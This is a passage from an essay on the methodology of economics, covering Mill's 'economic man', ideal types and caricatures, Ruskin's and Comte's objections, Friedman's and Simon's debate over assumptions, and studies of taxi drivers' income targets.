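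Favara concludes that we should judge a description by whether it suits the purpose, and that O'Neill's distinction is at best useless. That seems too harsh, because an economist who learns that part of his description is false also learns that he needs a further claim, such as one of Mäki's, to justify using it.

### Ideal types, approximations and caricatures

A false description can also be useful without being close to the truth. The German sociologist Max Weber called some of his concepts ideal types, including bureaucracy, capitalism and *homo economicus*. Mäki describes the procedure as abstracting features that several cases share and then accentuating them until no real case fits. Weber wanted to compare real actions with the type and explain the differences, not to classify the actions under it.

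Suppose a grocer would make the most money by closing at nine, but he closes at six. By comparing his hours with the ideal type of economic action, a historian can see that there are three hours to explain, and she may find that his involvement with his chapel explains them. Mäki calls this using a model as a benchmark. In other uses, the motives in the model explain the action, but here the explanation comes from what the theorist left out. Weber thought such comparisons were the only way to assess how much irrational influences had contributed to an action.

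A benchmark therefore needs less defence than a prediction, because its purpose is to reveal how people depart from it. The economist still has to work out correctly what pure economic action would be, or the historian will try to explain the wrong departure.

Gibbard and Varian distinguish approximations from caricatures. An economist who uses a model as an approximation believes that its conclusions are nearly true because its assumptions are nearly true. On their account, an economist who needs conclusions accurate to degree ε, say a price correct to within 5 per cent, supposes that there is a degree of accuracy δ that meets two conditions. The assumptions are true of the market in question to degree δ, and in any situation to which the model could apply, assumptions accurate to degree δ would give conclusions accurate to degree ε. Economists seldom have numbers for δ, but using a model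 as an approximation commits them to both claims.

Geometry satisfies the second condition in ordinary cases, so the surveyor can trust his answer when the hedges are slightly crooked, but economic man may not satisfy it. Suppose two bakers sell the same loaf, one for tenpence and the other for elevenpence. If customers care only about money, the baker charging elevenpence sells nothing. If each of his regular customers would pay an extra twopence to keep chatting with him, he keeps them all. Mill wrote that as the facts depart from the hypothesis, the economist must allow "a corresponding deviation" from his conclusion. The economist can do so here once he knows about the chatting, but his uncorrected conclusion is far from the truth even though the omitted motive is small.

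A caricature is a model that distorts on purpose to bring out one feature. Gibbard and Varian give the example of Michael Spence's work on why employers pay graduates more. Part of the reason may be that a degree picks out people who would have been good workers anyway. Spence began with a model in which education has no effect on how well people work. He did not believe this, or even think it was the best approximation that simple a model could give. But in a more accurate model, where education also improved people's work, he could not have isolated the effect he was interested in.

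Gibbard and Varian test a caricature by comparing it with others that distort the same situation in different ways. If they all lead to roughly the same conclusion, which Gibbard and Varian call robust, it probably doesn't depend on the details of any one of them. For example, economists usually assume that firms maximise profit perfectly. In some other models, firms are imperfect at this and the fittest survive, but the industry behaves in much the same way over the long run.

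Morgan and Knuuttila (2008) are more cautious about robustness in *Models and Modelling in Economics*, a survey of the philosophical literature. A result is robust in the fullest sense when independent methods, such as observation, experiment and mathematics, all support it. Agreement among models alone is weaker evidence, even when the models are independent. Economists' models usually aren't independent, because they are versions of the same model with a couple of assumptions changed. They may therefore agree because they all leave out the same thing, such as affection.

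Mill intended an approximation, and chose the hypothesis nearest to the truth among those equally simple. Later economists did not always aim for this. In *Economic Man as Model Man*, the historian Mary Morgan (2006) treats economic man as a "model man" whose character has changed over 250 years, and asks how well the labels of ideal type, idealisation and caricature fit him. Morgan and Knuuttila report her view that caricature adds features as well as exaggerating existing ones. An agent built this way resembles a science fiction character more than a simplified person.

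Writers in this debate use these terms differently. O'Neill treats abstraction and idealisation as opposites. Mäki's central idea is isolation, and Morgan and Knuuttila explain that he counts omission and idealisation as two techniques for achieving it. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright uses "idealisation" for changing a feature to make it easier to think about, which is close to simplification in the narrow sense, while other writers use the word for making a theory more general. O'Neill could therefore call Mill's omission of affection abstraction, while Mäki describes it as an implicit assumption that affection has no force. A critic who finds economics "too abstract" may be objecting to an omission or to a falsehood, which need different answers.

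### Ruskin's skeletons

In 1860 the art critic John Ruskin attacked political economy in *Unto This Last*. He did not doubt its conclusions if its terms were accepted, he wrote in a passage reproduced by The Victorian Web, but he was "simply uninterested in them", as he would be in a science of gymnastics "which assumed that men had no skeletons". In such a science, one might prove that it was a good idea to roll the students into pellets or stretch them into cables, and run into difficulties only when putting the skeletons back. Replying that the economists' conclusions were hypothetical would not answer Ruskin's objection, because he had already granted that they were.

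The comparison is unfair to Mill in one respect, because a gymnast needs a skeleton to do anything, whereas a corn merchant can sell to a stranger without feeling any affection for him.

Ruskin's other comparison is harder to answer. He wrote that economists had experimented on pure nitrogen and discovered the laws of this "very manageable gas", but that in practice they have to deal with its chloride. Nitrogen by itself is nearly inert, while nitrogen trichloride explodes very easily. Nobody could have predicted the explosion by studying nitrogen and chlorine separately and adding the results. Ruskin objects that affection and the other motives economists leave out change the nature of the ones they keep.

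If this is right, even pure abstraction is unsafe. Mill's condition assumes that the part stays the same when the rest of the whole is present, as a wheel does when fitted to a cart. We could correctly describe a person as wanting money and still know little about how she will respond when offered some.

Ruskin's essay is about masters and the people who work for them, so a housemaid makes a suitable example. She works ten hours a day for her wages, and because she is fond of the family, she sits up for an eleventh with a sick child. Other maids, without this fondness, will work an extra hour for a shilling. An economist who adds the two effects together predicts that if the family offers this maid a shilling, she will work twelve hours. But she may conclude from the offer that the family regards her kindness as something to buy, and stop work after ten hours, an hour earlier than if they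 had offered nothing. The economist could not have discovered this by studying the effects of money and fondness separately, however carefully.

The example shows only that motives can combine in this way. If the corn merchant likes a customer, he may take a shilling off the price, but he will still prefer a higher price to a lower one from everyone else. His affection only reduces what he earns, so Mill's method of correction works. Mill limited his agent to activities in which wealth is the main end, but this doesn't clearly exclude the housemaid, who took the job for the wages. Ruskin was wrong if he thought the objection ruled out the whole science, but it does mean that an economist needs evidence about how the motives combine in the kind of work he is studying before he relies on adding up their separate effects.

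### Putting things back

Defenders of idealisation often say that scientists can remove it later. The economist Tjalling Koopmans, whom Morgan and Knuuttila quote, described economic theory as a sequence of models that treat aspects of reality first in isolation and then "in combinations of increasing realism". Mill's plan of correcting the first result is similar. In *Deidealization*, Knuuttila and Morgan (2019) argue that economists often can't carry out such a plan by reversing their assumptions one at a time.

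One difficulty is that the missing factors differ in kind. Following the economist Marcel Boumans, Knuuttila and Morgan distinguish factors assumed to be absent, factors neglected because they are small, and factors held constant. Absent factors may depend on one another and on what is already in the model, so putting one back alters the rest, as fondness altered the effect of the shilling. Neglected factors that are small individually may be large together. An economist who has replaced a varied population with one average worker can't always tell how to restore the variety.

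Mathematical models raise a further problem because some of their assumptions are there to make the proofs work. An economist studying auctions, for example, may assume that the values bidders place on a painting are spread continuously over a range. The philosopher Anna Alexandrova asks whether it would be any more realistic to assume discrete values. It is already doubtful that people form beliefs about a painting's value by drawing a number from a probability distribution. The continuity assumption is a simplification in the narrow sense. The economist has no corresponding fact to replace it with, and the proof may fail without it.

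In 1921 the American economist Frank Knight gave economic man perfect knowledge of the present and perfect foresight. This idealisation is harder to reverse than by just making the agent ignorant of some things. Knight recognised two forms of ignorance: risk, where people can attach probabilities to what may happen, and genuine uncertainty, where they cannot. He also remarked later that an agent who knew everything would have no use for intelligence and would be a slot machine. Removing some of the agent's knowledge would not make it intelligent, so the economist would also have to supply the ability to reason, which Knuuttila and Morgan call "a considerable problem in artificial intelligence". Mill's agent is easier to repair in this respect, because he still has to judge which means will work.

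Corrections made for one use may also fail in another. When economists moved the model of supply and demand from goods to labour, they had to reinterpret unemployment as a choice to make people's behaviour fit the model. Knuuttila and Morgan trace the idea of "voluntary unemployment" to this change. The idea implied that people without jobs valued their leisure more than the wage, whether or not there were any vacancies.

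Much of this applies less to Mill than to his successors, since he reasoned in words and had few assumptions that served only to make a proof work. But Knuuttila and Morgan also point out that scientists often start with a simple model rather than reach it by removing things from the complicated world. Mill's account of his own science suggests that this happened with economic man. He compared the definition of a science to a city wall, which people usually build around existing houses, and he found his definition of man in the way economists already argued. Since they had not started with a whole person and removed his features one by one, an economist who wants to put back what is missing has no list to work from and has to find out what the missing motives are.

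## Deriving what the agent does and correcting the result

Mill thought an economist could work out what the desire for wealth would do by itself and then bring in the other influences one at a time. In the 1836 essay he described this as an analysis followed by a synthesis. The economist first breaks a state of society down into its elements and learns from the experience of individuals what each element does, including "how much of the effect follows from so much of the cause" when nothing counteracts it. He then combines the separate effects to find what all the causes will do at once.

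Deriving and correcting the result takes five steps. The economist finds the law of each cause, deduces what that cause would do alone, combines the results, allows for anything peculiar to the case, and compares his answer with what happened. Mill took this order from astronomy. He wrote that nobody could explain the earth's orbit without first knowing the laws of two forces, the one that pulls the earth towards the sun and the one that carries it onward.

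### A worker's savings

A small example illustrates the steps, though Mill gave no numerical example and the notation here is modern. A worker earns 6 pence an hour and can work at most 12 hours a day. Ignoring the worker's food and rent, the economist wants to know how much he will save.

If the worker cares only about wealth, he works all 12 hours, spends nothing on luxuries and saves 72 pence.

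Now suppose he also dislikes labour, and that working *h* hours is as bad for him as losing *h*²/2 pence. The first hour is as bad as losing half a penny, and the twelfth is as bad as losing 11½ pence. He chooses *h* to make 6*h* − *h*²/2 as large as possible. After *h* hours, working slightly longer earns him 6 pence an hour but is as bad as losing *h* pence an hour, so he stops after six hours. He earns 36 pence and saves all of it.

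Suppose instead that he doesn't mind work but spends two-thirds of his earnings on present luxury. He works 12 hours, earns 72 pence, spends 48 and saves 24. If he has both counter-motives, he works six hours, earns 36 pence, spends 24 and saves 12.

| What affects the worker | Hours | Earned | Spent on luxury | Saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desire for wealth only | 12 | 72 | 0 | 72 |
| Wealth and dislike of labour | 6 | 36 | 0 | 36 |
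| Wealth and taste for luxury | 12 | 72 | 48 | 24 |
| Wealth and both counter-motives | 6 | 36 | 24 | 12 |
| All three, with a customary 8-hour day | 8 | 48 | 32 | 16 |

An economist who simply added the separate effects would get the wrong answer. Dislike of labour alone lowers the worker's saving by 36 pence, and the taste for luxury alone lowers it by 48. Subtracting both from 72 gives minus 12, so he would have to borrow 12 pence a day, although neither motive gives him any reason to borrow. Adding the effects counts 24 pence twice, because the worker gives up 36 pence of earnings by going home early and would have spent two-thirds of that on luxuries anyway.

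The laws still combine even though their effects don't add. With both counter-motives, the worker still stops when more work would be a greater burden to him than the pay is worth, and he still spends two-thirds of what he has earned, so applying the first law and then the second gives the right answer.

Even so, the calculation assumes that when the worker decides how long to stay, he values a penny for beer as much as a penny saved, and neither law includes that assumption. Suppose he values only the savings and regards his spending as a weakness he can't help. An hour's work is then worth 2 pence to him instead of 6, so he goes home after two hours and saves 4 pence. The two versions of the worker behave identically when only one of the counter-motives is acting, so an economist could know exactly what each motive does alone and still not know whether the worker will save 12 pence or 4.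 Leslie's observation that most English workers exerted themselves for immediate enjoyment favours the first version, but it is an observation about the two motives together.

### Disturbing causes

Suppose everyone in the worker's town works an eight-hour day by custom, so he works eight hours instead of six. He now earns 48 pence, spends 32 and saves 16. The custom is a disturbing cause, Mill's term for a circumstance that affects a particular case but is not common enough for the general theory to include.

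Mill distinguished two kinds of disturbing causes. Some act through the desire for wealth, and the economist can handle these with his usual methods by adding what Mill called a supplementary chapter or theorem for the case in hand. Others act through a different part of human nature and belong to a different science. Mill warned that someone who has studied only political economy will fail if he tries to apply it to these cases.

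The eight-hour day could be of either kind. If employers won't hire anyone for a shorter day, the worker accepts because eight hours are better for him than none, since they pay 48 pence and cost him the equivalent of 32. If he is free to leave after six hours but would be ashamed to walk out in front of his workmates, the economist has to know something about shame. Both explanations predict that he saves 16 pence, but their predictions could differ if one employer began to offer six-hour shifts. A worker who had stayed eight hours only because no shorter day was available would take one, while a worker who had stayed out of shame might not.

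Mill compared disturbing causes to friction in mechanics. At first people may only have guessed how much to subtract from a calculated result for friction, but they later learned its laws and could calculate it. He expected the same to happen with many disturbing causes. Because they have their own laws, he thought it more accurate to call them "concurrent" with the main cause than "disturbing". Once the economist knows those laws, correcting for them doesn't make the reasoning less exact. Mill claimed that the only uncertainty left is whether the economist has noticed every circumstance of the case. That was too confident, because with the worker who might save 12 pence or 4, it is also uncertain how known motives combine.

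The comparison with friction is also misleading because it suggests that the correction always goes the same way. The customary day raises this worker's saving by 4 pence, but it would lower the saving of a man who cared only about wealth by 24 pence, from 72 to 48. An economist who measures the custom's effect on saving in one town therefore can't apply that figure to another. He can assume only that the custom brings people's hours to eight, and must work out the effect on saving again.

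### Tendencies instead of exceptions

Mill thought that a reasonably advanced science has no exceptions, so on his view the man who stays for eight hours is not an exception to the rule that people dislike labour. His example was a balloon, which seems to break the law that heavy bodies fall. The law is that all heavy bodies tend to fall, and the balloon has this tendency too, but the air holds it up. Mill attributed this to the resistance of the atmosphere. A physicist would now attribute it to buoyancy, but Mill's point still holds, because air also buoys up a falling stone very slightly. Both laws apply in every case, and people speak of an exception only when the less conspicuous one has the greater effect.

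A tendency in this sense is what a cause would produce if nothing else interfered. The man who stays for eight hours still tends to go home after six. The last two hours pay him 12 pence but cost him the equivalent of 14, so he would leave if he could. Mill thought that people who generalise too boldly usually go wrong by asserting a result when they have shown only a tendency, rather than by covering too many cases.

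Hausman's modern example is the minimum wage. Statistics on its relation to unemployment are mixed, and there are none for an extremely high minimum wage. But everyday experience suggests that firms try to keep costs down and can often choose methods that need fewer workers. A high minimum wage makes methods that need many workers more expensive, so Hausman concludes there is good reason to expect more unemployment. In Mill's terms, the argument establishes a tendency, but not how many jobs a particular town will lose or whether something else there will create as many.

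Mill allowed exceptions in practical matters, where someone must either act or not. Suppose a savings bank opens branches only in towns where the typical worker saves at least 15 pence a day. It would open one in a town where he saves 16 pence but not in a town where he saves 12. The eight-hour day is a modest correction for the science, but it reverses the bank's decision.

### Comparing the answer with the facts

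Mill thought that an economist should check his predictions because he can never be sure that he knows every cause at work. If he did know them all, checking would gain him little. Studying some causes closely draws his attention away from others, and careful deduction can make matters worse, because people tend to take a system's neatness as evidence that it is true. Someone who overlooks a cause, Mill wrote, may reason correctly from all the others "and only be the further wrong". Often only a failed prediction would make him look for the missing cause.

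Suppose the economist predicts that the worker will save 12 pence and finds that he saves 16. The worker may be working eight hours instead of six, or he may be working six hours and spending 20 of his 36 pence instead of 24. The economist has to find out his hours to tell which. A correct prediction can also mislead the economist. A man who works eight hours and spends three-quarters of his 48 pence saves 12, as predicted, although the model is wrong about both his hours and his spending.

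Comparison with the facts can therefore expose an omission, but Mill denied that we could discover the laws of society that way. In 1836 he had said that nobody was likely to find two nations that differed only in their trade policy. In a chapter of *A System of Logic* on experimental reasoning about society, he argued that no such pair could exist, because nations have reasons for their tariffs and two nations alike in everything else would have the same tariff. This seems too strong, since a few votes in a legislature can settle a tariff, and two countries might then differ in little else of importance. His next argument is better. If a country with high tariffs is richer than two free-trading countries, each of which has a different half of its other advantages, the tariffs may still have done nothing, because only the rich country has both sets of advantages.

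Observation can also supply quantities that deduction cannot. In *A System of Logic*, Mill cites a newspaper report by an official who had investigated many bankruptcies and found that misconduct had caused far more of them than misfortune had. A theorist could have listed both causes without investigating any bankruptcies, but could not have known which was more common. Similarly, someone has to count how many workers keep an eight-hour day.

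Testing a prediction about a whole country is harder. The only case that really fits the prediction is the one it was made for, and the government has already acted by the time the result is known. Mill thought the economist should instead test other conclusions drawn from the same laws, and should be able to explain the main existing facts about a country's trade and industry before advising it. If he can't explain one of them, either he is missing facts or his theory is incomplete.

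Mill gave verification a larger place over time. In 1836 he said that checking the hypothesis against actual cases belonged to the application of the science, not to the science itself. In the *Logic* he made it an essential third step, after induction and deduction, and wrote that confidence in a science of this kind rests on the agreement between reasoning and observation. Scholars still disagree about how much weight he gave it. Bee and Desmarais-Tremblay, citing the economist D. Wade Hands, note that Mill never told economists to reject a theory because it had failed a test. He came fairly close in 1836, when he wrote that a failed prediction often shows that the argument rests on too few of the causes, and not always on the most important ones. By that standard, the failure of rents and profits to follow Ricardo's predictions should have worried him more than it did.

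### Mechanical and chemical combination

Mill's procedure depends on each cause having the same effect in combination as it has alone. In *Of the Composition of Causes*, another chapter of the *Logic*, he contrasts two ways causes can act together. If one force pushes a body north and another pushes it east, the body ends up exactly where it would have if the forces had acted one after the other. Hydrogen and oxygen, by contrast, make water, which has hardly any of the properties of either gas. We can calculate the first kind of result from the laws of the separate causes, but we have to discover the second by experiment. Mill called the first kind of combination the composition of causes, and took mechanics as its model and chemistry as the model for the second.

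Mill treats two different conditions as one. He first says that deduction succeeds only if the law that describes each cause acting alone also correctly describes its part in the joint effect. He then defines the composition of causes more strictly, as the case where the joint effect equals the sum of the separate effects, and elsewhere in the *Logic* he says that social effects amount "precisely to the sum". The worker's savings meet the first condition but not the second, because the joint effect differs from the sum by 24 pence.

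One of Mill's own examples fails it too. A stream runs into one end of a reservoir while a drain empties it at the other. Mill says the result is the same as if the drain had run for half an hour first and the stream for half an hour afterwards. He admits in a footnote that this isn't quite true, because the drain slows as the water falls and the pressure drops. He thought this made no difference to the principle, and it makes none to the weaker condition, since the stream and the drain each obey the same law throughout. But the amount that drains away depends on how much water the stream has brought in, just as the worker's spending depends on how much he has earned, so the separate effects do not sum to the joint one.

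Measuring the effects as proportions makes them combine correctly for the two counter-motives, but not for the customary day. Dislike of labour halves the worker's saving and the taste for luxury cuts it to a third, and a half of a third of 72 is 12, the correct figure. But the customary day cuts the saving of the man who cares only about wealth by a third and raises the saving of the man with both counter-motives by a third, so it has no single proportional effect that could be combined with the others.

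Mill had a general reason for treating society as mechanical. In the chapter on experimental reasoning, he wrote that people who come together are not "converted into another kind of substance", as hydrogen and oxygen are when they form water, but obey the same laws of human nature as they do individually. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks that nations have laws unconnected with the people in them, but it doesn't answer Ruskin, whose comparison with the explosive chloride of nitrogen was about motives combining within one person.

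Mill was less sure about a single mind. In a chapter of *A System of Logic* on causes that interfere with one another, he accepts that some laws of mind are of the chemical kind, which he calls heteropathic. Several simple impulses can combine into a complex passion that is not their sum and does not resemble them. Nobody can separate the passion back into those impulses the way a chemist can separate water into hydrogen and oxygen. Mill thought we could discover such laws only slowly, by studying the simple feelings and experimenting with combinations of them.

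He could reconcile this with his economics by saying that the chemical combination happens before the economist's analysis begins. He held that laws produced by a chemical combination can later combine mechanically, so the desire for wealth might be a compound of simpler impulses and still, once formed, steadily oppose the dislike of labour. This explanation fits the worker but not the housemaid whose fondness for the family turns to resentment when they offer her a shilling, because her resentment arises while the motives the economist studies are at work.

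### Comte's objection

The French philosopher Auguste Comte objected to an earlier step in the procedure. Bee and Desmarais-Tremblay report that in his *Cours de philosophie positive* he argued that all the parts of social life are connected and that nobody can study them separately. If he was right, economists were wrong to isolate the pursuit of wealth. Comte wanted to start with generalisations from history and then connect them with human nature, which reverses Mill's order.

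Mill accepted Comte's order for the general science of society. He also agreed that anything that noticeably affects one part of society affects all the others through it, as with the organs of a body, and that no cause will have exactly the same effect in two societies. But he argued that economists can study production and trade separately, just as doctors study the stomach separately from the lungs, although each depends on the health of the whole body. His reason was that production and trade depend "in the first resort" mainly on one kind of cause, the desire for a greater gain over a smaller one.

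Comte's objection still has force where the result of a calculation changes something the calculation held fixed. Suppose the worker's wage rises from 6 pence an hour to 10. He now works ten hours, earns 100 pence and, if he still spends two-thirds, saves about 33. But if all his neighbours are paid more too, they may buy better clothes and furniture, and he may have to spend nine-tenths of his earnings to keep up with them. He then saves 10 pence, which is less than he saved on the lower wage, whereas an economist who treated the two-thirds as fixed would have predicted that his saving would rise.

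Mill limited his claim in a way that partly answers this objection. He wrote that a separate science is useful only where differences of character between nations and periods have a secondary influence. He thought economics met this condition. But a people's character affects the working of its government at every step, so he concluded that there could be no separate science of government, which rules out the kind of deduction his father had attempted in 1820.

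Mill thought that many conclusions were only locally true, even in economics. English economists usually assumed that labourers, capitalists and landlords were three distinct classes, free to ask what they liked for their labour, capital and land. That was true of England and Scotland but not of slave countries, or of much of France, where many farm labourers owned the land they worked. Mill thought that economists could still use their method in such places by reworking the argument from premises that were true there.

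Adding every connection that Comte mentioned would not have solved the problem either. Mill pointed out that astronomers could not calculate exactly how even three bodies attract one another, and that an economist's uncertainty grows faster and faster as he adds causes. He therefore settled for a science of tendencies. A government that knew these tendencies might not be able to predict the future, but it could encourage the helpful ones and guard against the rest.

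### Cartwright's capacities

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright offered a modern defence of this kind of science in 1989. According to Hausman, she held that economists are trying to identify causal capacities, and that econometrics, the statistical study of economic data, can help. A capacity is a power that something keeps from one setting to another, whether or not its usual result appears. Aspirin has the capacity to relieve headaches even if a noisy room keeps a patient's head aching after he takes it. Several other philosophers and economists, increasingly including Hausman himself, think that economic theories describe causal mechanisms and tendencies.

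This is close to what Mill meant by a tendency, but it doesn't depend on his claim that effects add up. The worker's dislike of labour can be a stable capacity even though it lowers his saving by 36 pence when he has no taste for luxury and by only 12 when he has one. Cartwright also gave statistics a larger role than Mill, who doubted that comparing complicated cases could reveal the laws of their causes.

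This depends on the motive really being stable, and a determined defender can make almost any motive look stable. When the housemaid stops work early because the family has offered her a shilling, the defender can say that the shilling kept its capacity to encourage work but that its capacity to give offence was stronger. That may well be true, but the explanation is empty if the only evidence that she was offended is that she stopped work. It would have better support if she also refused a shilling for minding the child on her afternoon off, yet gladly accepted a present that cost the family as much.

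## Testing whether the omitted motives matter

A thin agent lacks nearly every motive real people have, so a critic can always name a missing one. An economist needs to know whether adding it would change the answer. Adding the missing motive would change the answer for the housemaid who took offence at a shilling, but hardly for the corn merchant who likes one of his customers. Economists have disagreed about whether to test this by a model's predictions alone or by examining its assumptions as well.

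### Friedman's case for judging by predictions

The economist Milton Friedman argued in his 1953 essay "The Methodology of Positive Economics" (reprinted in Hausman's anthology *The Philosophy of Economics*, 2008) that the only test of a theory is whether it correctly predicts the class of phenomena it is meant to explain. Other economists had asked businessmen how they set their prices, and the answers didn't match the theory that firms maximise profit. Friedman thought this irrelevant because economists had designed the theory to explain prices and quantities, not what businessmen say about them.

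Friedman's main example is the law of falling bodies. In a vacuum, a dropped body falls ½*gt*² feet in *t* seconds, where *g* is about 32. The formula works well for a compact ball dropped from a roof and very badly for a feather, although the air pressure is 15 pounds per square inch in both cases. We therefore can't tell from the pressure alone whether it is close enough to zero for the formula to work. Friedman concluded that assumptions in economics are likewise never fully realistic, and that we can find out whether they are good enough for a given purpose only by seeing whether the theory works.

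He also claimed that important theories have wildly inaccurate assumptions, because they explain a great deal while ignoring most of the circumstances. This confuses abstraction, which leaves something out, with idealisation, which assumes something false. The formula for a falling ball leaves out who drops it, but it also falsely assumes that the ball falls in a vacuum.

Friedman defended some false assumptions by arguing that things behave as if they were true. He suggested that the leaves on a tree are positioned as if each leaf sought the most sunlight and knew the laws of physics needed to find it. Leaves know nothing, but the hypothesis correctly implies that they are usually denser on the south side. Likewise, an expert billiard player makes his shots as if he had calculated the angles. Friedman argued that firms behave as if they knew their costs and the demand for their goods and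 maximised their expected returns, because firms that behave very differently tend to lose money and close. Pantaleoni had made a similar appeal to natural selection in 1889.

### What "as if" can mean

Using an as-if model means claiming only that an agent behaves as though it followed a rule, not that it actually follows one. Lehtinen (2013), in *Three kinds of ‘as-if’ claims*, shows that economists use the phrase to make several different claims. He calls an assumption accurate if it describes the behaviour correctly, and realistic if it is based on the behaviour's actual causes. The hypothesis about leaves is fairly accurate but not at all realistic.

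| What the economist means by "as if" | Example | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The behaviour is wrong, but the error doesn't affect the result | People behave as if they optimise | The result changes when people in the model optimise less well |
| Other causes exist, but their effect is negligible | People behave as if only self-interest moved them | People often act differently because of another motive |
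| The behaviour is right, but the thoughts are invented | Leaves lie as if they sought sunlight | The leaves lie somewhere else |
| The economist takes no view of the thoughts | Eve chooses as though she were maximising a utility function | Eve's choices don't fit any such function |

The last column partly extends Lehtinen's account, but it shows why the dispute over the businessmen was so confused. What businessmen say about their reasoning doesn't matter if an economist claims only that firms charge certain prices, but it is evidence, though not conclusive, if he claims that they charge those prices because they want the largest profit.

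### Why inspect the assumptions as well

The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon replied to Friedman in 1963, in a short paper in the same anthology. He separated the theory into the claims that businessmen want the most profit and can calculate how to get it, and the claim that market prices and quantities settle at the levels that maximise profit. Friedman held that the claims about businessmen could be false as long as the claim about markets was true. Simon answered that nobody had ever observed the claim about markets to be true. To check whether a baker's price of tenpence maximises his profit, an economist would have to know how many loaves he would sell at every other price, and the baker himself doesn't know that. The appeal to natural selection has the same weakness, since nobody can identify the firms that maximise profit and see whether they are the ones that survive.

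Simon's objection doesn't apply to every prediction. An economist can observe whether bread becomes more expensive after a tax on flour without knowing which price is best for the baker. But many different accounts of how bakers set prices imply that it will, so a price rise gives little support to any one of them.

Hausman replies in "Why Look Under the Hood?" that even if economists want only correct predictions about a limited class of phenomena, it doesn't follow that they should look only at those predictions when they assess a theory. A used-car buyer wants only a car that drives safely, cheaply and comfortably, but a test drive is a small sample of how it will drive, so a sensible buyer also has a mechanic look at the engine. The mechanic's opinion matters most when the car has broken down or the buyer wants to use it in new conditions. Hausman thinks the same applies to theories,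 because we need them mainly for cases where we don't yet know the answer.

Suppose an economist has successfully predicted how corn merchants respond to prices and now wants to predict how nurses will respond to a bonus. He has no record of success with nurses, but he can ask whether money is the main reason they accept extra shifts, and whether they might take offence at the offer, as the housemaid did. Friedman would have to tell him to wait and see how the nurses respond. But Friedman conceded that economists must sometimes judge a theory before they can test it properly, and that questionnaires can help them revise one that has failed. Those concessions grant much of what Hausman wants.

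A false assumption may be acceptable if its falsity makes little difference to the problem at hand. Hausman remarks that a broken air-conditioner hardly matters in Alaska. Economists often assume that people can divide goods into infinitely small amounts, which is about as harmless in a market for grain. Simon warned that when statisticians call a departure from a theory "significant", they mean that it is unlikely to be due to chance, but an economist needs to know whether it is large enough to matter.

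### Taxi drivers and income targets

Economic man wants wealth and dislikes labour, so we would expect him to work more when his pay rises temporarily. A New York taxi driver who leases a cab for a 12-hour shift, for example, keeps his fares and can stop whenever he likes. He should work longer on an unusually busy day and rest on a slower one, because one good day hardly changes how rich he is.

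Now suppose he cares about reaching $240 every day. When he earns $20 an hour he drives for 12 hours, and when he earns $30 he goes home after eight. Over the two days he makes $480 in 20 hours, although he could have made $520 by working eight hours on the slow day and 12 on the busy one. Economists explain such a target by loss aversion, which means that falling $20 short bothers him more than an extra $20 would please him, and neither of Mill's counter-motives covers this.

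The two accounts imply different elasticities of hours, roughly the percentage by which hours change when hourly earnings rise by 1 per cent. A driver who always stops at his earnings target has an elasticity of −1, while economic man should have a positive elasticity when the rise is temporary.

Camerer, Babcock and colleagues (1997), in *Labor Supply of New York City Cabdrivers*, used three samples of drivers' records. The largest covered 1,044 shifts by 484 drivers, and the smallest covered 70 shifts by 13 drivers. In two of the samples, drivers worked significantly fewer hours on days when they earned more per hour. For inexperienced drivers, the elasticity of hours worked with respect to hourly earnings averaged about −1.

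Researchers calculate a driver's hourly earnings by dividing the day's takings by the hours worked, so an error in the hours also distorts the wage. Suppose a driver takes $200 in eight hours, or $25 an hour. If someone misreads his handwritten sheet as ten hours, he appears to have worked longer for only $20 an hour. This distortion, known as division bias, makes long days look badly paid even if drivers have no targets. Camerer and colleagues therefore used the earnings of other drivers on the same date to judge how good a day had been. In their two larger samples, this made the elasticities more negative, between about −0.9 and −1.3.

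Farber (2014), in *Why You Can't Find a Taxi in the Rain*, repeated the analysis with electronic records of New York taxi trips from 2009 to 2013. His main sample covered 5,047,343 shifts by 8,802 drivers. The elasticity of drivers' hours with respect to their own hourly earnings was −0.10, but it was 0.59 when he used a separate group of drivers to measure how well each day paid. It was higher on night shifts (0.63) than day shifts (0.37), perhaps because a day driver has to hand the cab over at a fixed time.

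A target might still matter to a driver, but only on fairly ordinary days, since he would pass it early and keep going on a very good day and give up before reaching it on a very bad one. Farber therefore looked separately at the days when earnings were closest to what drivers could have expected. The elasticity was lower on those days, at 0.38, but still far from −1. He also found that new drivers with low elasticities were more likely to leave the trade, while those who stayed became more responsive. This may explain why Camerer and colleagues found the strongest signs of targets among beginners.

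According to a popular application of the target theory, taxis are scarce in the rain because drivers earn more, reach their targets early and go home. Farber found about 7 per cent fewer taxis on the street in rainy hours, but drivers earned no more per hour than in dry ones, because slower traffic offset the extra time they spent carrying passengers. He concluded that some drivers stop because driving in the rain is unpleasant. If he is right, the dislike of labour, which Mill included, explains the shortage better than the earnings target, which Mill left out.

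Economists disagree about whether income targets matter. Duong, Chu and Yao (2023), in *Taxi Drivers’ Response to Cancellations and No-Shows*, studied drivers in Singapore who lost income when passengers cancelled or didn't show up, and found support for income targets. Buchholz, Shum and Xu, in *Rethinking Reference Dependence*, used New York data and reached the opposite conclusion. In their model, drivers decide whether to stop by considering what they can expect to earn from then on, which produces the patterns other economists had attributed to bias.

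Experiments avoid some of these difficulties because the researcher decides who earns more. Andersen, Brandon and colleagues (2025) ran experiments with vendors in an Indian open-air market. Vendors who received an hourly supplement worked longer, though only after a day's delay. When a customer working for the researchers overpaid, vendors worked as long as before. A vendor with a daily earnings target should have gone home early, because the overpayment brought him closer to it.

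*Labor Supply among Homeless Street-Paper Sellers* (Ekman, Jakobsson and Kotsadam, 2026) reports the newest experiment. In Stockholm, 109 street-paper sellers, most of them homeless, watched a coin flip decide who would get a bonus on the October issue. The winners received 10 kronor on top of the usual 40 for each copy sold through a mobile payment system. After adjustment for earlier sales, they sold about 23 more copies (21 per cent) than the others, who averaged 111. Sellers aiming for a fixed monthly income would have sold about 20 per cent fewer.

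The size of the effect is uncertain. Without the largest seller, it falls to about 12 copies and is no longer clearly different from zero. The sellers due to get their bonus in November also knew this in advance, so they may have put off some of their work. Ekman and colleagues therefore treat the result mainly as evidence against targets, not as a measurement of how strongly sellers respond to pay.

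They also analysed the sellers' earlier records as economists had analysed taxi drivers', and found a large negative elasticity, most of which seems to have come from division bias. Without the experiment, an economist might have concluded that these sellers had income targets. Mill treated a failed prediction as a sign that the economist had overlooked a cause, but faulty measurements can also make a prediction appear to fail.

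On balance, an economist who leaves out income targets will usually be right that people work more when their pay rises temporarily, but should be more careful about people who need a particular sum that day. Ekman and colleagues cite a study of Kenyan bicycle-taxi drivers whose hours depended on their daily need for cash.

### Markets with random traders

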